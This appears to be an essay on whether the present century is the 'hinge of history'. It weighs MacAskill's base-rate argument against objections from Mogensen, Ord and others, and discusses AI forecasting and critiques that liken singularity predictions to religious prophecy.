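The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known claim about influence. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought humanity was passing through its most dangerous period, but would survive it if people acted wisely, and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he suggested that, if there are no other intelligent beings, this might even be the most critical period in the history of the universe.

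MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit hardly argued for any of this. MacAskill finds two views that might support it. One is that people now have weapons that could destroy humanity but have not yet learned to control the danger. The other, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that superintelligence will soon lock in the values that govern the future.

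He defines a time as influential if a given amount of money or effort, spent directly on doing good, can be expected to achieve a lot then. This definition suits the practical question of whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At 5 per cent interest, money grows about 17,000-fold in two hundred years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

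MacAskill's main objection to the hinge claim starts from base rates. He says that people should assume, before looking at any evidence, that they are equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. Someone in Scotland, which has 5.4 million people, should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest people there. If humanity settles even 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way, perhaps a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

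Good evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Its strength can be measured by how many times more likely people are to see it if the claim is true than if it is false. By MacAskill's account, a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about ten million. He doubted that informal arguments about future technology could be anywhere near that strong.

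He also argued that anyone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. His earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), lists periods in which people could easily have thought the same, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. If even one century in a hundred gives people this impression falsely, having the impression multiplies the odds that it is true by 100 at most.

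MacAskill's examples of how events look bigger from close up include the Chinese statesman Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". This example works less well than MacAskill intended, because Li Si exaggerated but had recognised a real turning point as he lived through it. Qin united China in 221 BC, and although the dynasty soon collapsed, the ideal of a single Chinese empire lasted for more than two thousand years.

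MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time and should keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, and knew nothing of most of the dangers that could end humanity. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed their money on to later generations than tried to improve the distant future directly. If people in 2300 are as far ahead of us in knowledge, then by the same reasoning we should pass our money on to them.

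### Where to set the starting probability

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was the hinge because humanity might not survive. MacAskill's version says that people today are among the most influential out of an astronomical number who will ever live, so it assumes that humanity survives. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that anyone who knew this version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction.

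If survival is uncertain, the starting probability rises enormously. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90 per cent chance that a trillion trillion more will follow. The average of these two populations is still close to a trillion trillion, so it is tempting to conclude that the chance of being among the million most influential is still about one in a million trillion. But the correct method is to work out the chance in each case and then average the chances:

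0.1 × (1 million / 7.7 billion) + 0.9 × (almost nothing) = about 1 in 77,000

Raising that probability to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, compared with about a hundred million billion when starting from MacAskill's figure.

Nearly all of that one in 77,000 comes from the case in which everyone dies soon, where people alive today rank highly mainly because nobody comes after them. In a 2020 correction to his blog post, MacAskill had already explained that he meant to ask whether this century is both the most influential and followed by an enormous future. The two philosophers are therefore assessing different claims. Mogensen's corresponds to the fear that superintelligence will kill everyone, and MacAskill's to the expectation that it will permanently set the values of a civilisation that lasts for a billion years.

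Mogensen also finds the argument from growing influence puzzling, because causes come before their effects. People in 1600 affected everything that has happened since, including what people believe and can do today. MacAskill can call them less influential only by counting much of that effect as investment, and Mogensen says MacAskill never clearly separates investment from direct spending. The argument also implies that people today are more influential than anyone before them. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so by MacAskill's method that claim should also start with a low probability.

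Toby Ord objected to spreading the probability evenly across centuries, which makes the hinge as likely to come in the ten-millionth century as in the first. If the future can be settled only once, and there is some chance of this happening in each century, it will probably be settled early. With a 1 per cent chance per century, there is a 63 per cent chance that it happens within the first hundred centuries, even if civilisation then lasts for a billion years.

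According to MacAskill, Ord proposed a starting probability based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical rule. MacAskill replied that this rule would have placed the most influential people in the past, and that its results depend on which group one counts. He accepts that there are reasons to expect early people to be influential, but wants to treat them as evidence rather than include them in the starting probability. Both approaches should give similar results if they take these reasons into account.

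### What growth rates add

MacAskill thinks the strongest evidence for the hinge is how fast the economy is growing. Even growth of 2 per cent a year cannot last, because after 10,000 years the economy would have to produce ten billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So growth must eventually slow, and the period of fast growth will be a tiny part of a long history. People also discover new technologies faster during such a period, so they are more likely to find one that decides the future.

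This evidence can greatly raise the probability that this century is the most influential. If civilisation lasts a billion years, it has ten million centuries, and if all are equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a chance of one in ten million. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential century falls within the 10,000 years or so in which growth could be this fast, and that chance is shared equally among those hundred centuries, each has a chance of one in 1,000. Further evidence with a Bayes factor of 100, a strength that MacAskill says statisticians call decisive, would raise this to about one in eleven. The low starting probability is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the comparison with royal flushes implies, although evidence that strong is still needed.

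MacAskill adds that everyone now lives on one planet, so one group can reach everybody else almost at once, and any given sum is a larger share of the total than it would be in a civilisation spread across many stars. But he says both arguments apply about equally to any century in the next few thousand years. If the most influential time is in 2400, investing is still the right choice today. Fast growth may even reduce some people's influence, because it is hard to make plans that take centuries to produce results when technology keeps changing.

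### MacAskill changes his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had largely moved away from his earlier position. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. He had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting. One is to assume that broad trends will continue and that the present is probably not special. The other is to study how a particular process works and work out where it will lead, as some people did in early 2020 when they saw that coronavirus cases were growing exponentially. He thought the second method had better predicted the course of the pandemic, solar power and AI.

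He acknowledged weaknesses in this comparison. He wished he had kept score more formally, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, did not share many of his views about AI. The forecasters who impressed him also came largely from his own intellectual circle, so he was more likely to hear about their successes.

He argued more convincingly from investment that the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress, because AI was growing from a tiny fraction of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. Unlike economic growth in general, this is a reason to single out a particular decade. In his 2020 paper, he had said that this kind of evidence was missing.

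Even so, MacAskill does not think this century will settle everything. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third by 2100. That is a huge drop for one century out of perhaps millions, but it leaves about two-thirds for later. The figure is an average, so it is also consistent with a one-in-three chance that almost everything gets settled this century and a two-in-three chance that almost nothing does.

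### The resemblance to prophecy

Many critics think claims this large belong to religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, the present world is corrupt, a perfect one is about to replace it, and the faithful receive purified bodies to live in it. In the modern version, biology is the source of the corruption, the new world belongs to intelligent machines, and people copy their minds into computers instead of rising from the dead.

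*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) names several other critics who have said much the same about Kurzweil. One group called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning based on faith. Some of Kurzweil's own statements support this criticism. When asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet", and he has described the singularity as humanity's destiny.

The resemblance is much weaker in other writers' work. Vinge's 1993 paper does not promise salvation and treats human extinction as a real possibility. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment has no chosen people or final day.

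A forecast that resembles a prophecy can still be true. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors set up a peaceful world state. The plot resembles an apocalypse, with a new order following destruction. An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima 31 years later, but no world state followed. Wells had evidence for the bombs, since physicists had already discovered that atoms contain enormous energy, but he based the world state on little more than hope.

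The resemblance can still be a reason to discount someone's confidence. If people would like to believe a story whether or not it was true, the number of believers is poor evidence for it. Kurzweil, who will be 97 in 2045, predicts that people will escape ageing and death at about the last moment he could benefit. That is a good reason to be wary of his dates, but it has no bearing on how much of Anthropic's research AI systems were doing in August 2026, which anyone with access to the company's records could check.

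Forecasts of the end of the world also have a terrible record. The followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. MacAskill's suspicion about people who think they live at the hinge of history applies to such cases. But Miller worked out his date from the Bible. A forecast based on measurements of AI research has more in common with other technology forecasts, which are often but not always wrong.

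### How people read the history of technology

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue more broadly that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how to interpret the history of technology, and only secondarily about AI. They divide people who expect a transformation, whom they call transformationalists, into those who think it inevitable and those who think it likely. They also divide sceptics into those who make rival forecasts, such as Modis, and those who doubt that anyone can forecast so far ahead.

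In their view, everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions, openly or not, and science cannot prove any of the answers:

1. Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles, at about the same rate, or more slowly?

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams made an early attempt to predict the future from past trends. He noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended the law to human thought, which he expected to follow "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's argument a century later had much the same form but used computer chips instead of coal.

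They suspect that such assumptions remain in more cautious work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, so many probably already took the singularity seriously.

On the other side, Fisher and Severini cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued that without a good measure of success, AI has to learn from human examples and is unlikely to do better than people.

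Fisher and Severini published in January 2025, and the evidence since then has answered more of their questions than they expected. Their first question, whether AI is really intelligent, matters less than it seemed to. The Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not Claude understands the proof, and if AI keeps making discoveries like that, it can change history without anyone settling the question. The proof also fits Acemoglu's distinction, because success in mathematics is easy to measure. There is far less evidence about work where success is hard to measure, such as management and design.

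On the second question, they say that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must assume that history has worked in roughly the same way over the long term. This is a fair description of Kurzweil, but not of Good, whose argument uses no historical trend. GovAI's estimate of 17 months relies on data from AI research, so errors in Kurzweil's dates for events since the Big Bang would not affect it.

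Measurement can now partly answer their third question. METR's findings suggest that new ideas have more than offset the obstacles in Anthropic's research, but world economic growth shows no sign of this yet. Which is the better guide to the next twenty years depends on whether AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and people still disagree about what history implies about that. Fisher and Severini are therefore closer to right about what AI will do to society than about what AI systems will be able to do.

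They also warn that belief in a transformation can help bring it about. Companies and governments that think superhuman AI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do, and if enough of them act on this, that alone may make it inevitable.

This belief also conflicts with the claim that people today have unusual influence. Fisher and Severini quote Altman as calling the coming future "unstoppable". If nobody could stop or redirect it, the singularity might be the largest change in history, but people alive now would have no influence over it. Karnofsky's and Parfit's arguments both depend on people being able to affect the outcome, as does any claim that this is the century in which to act.
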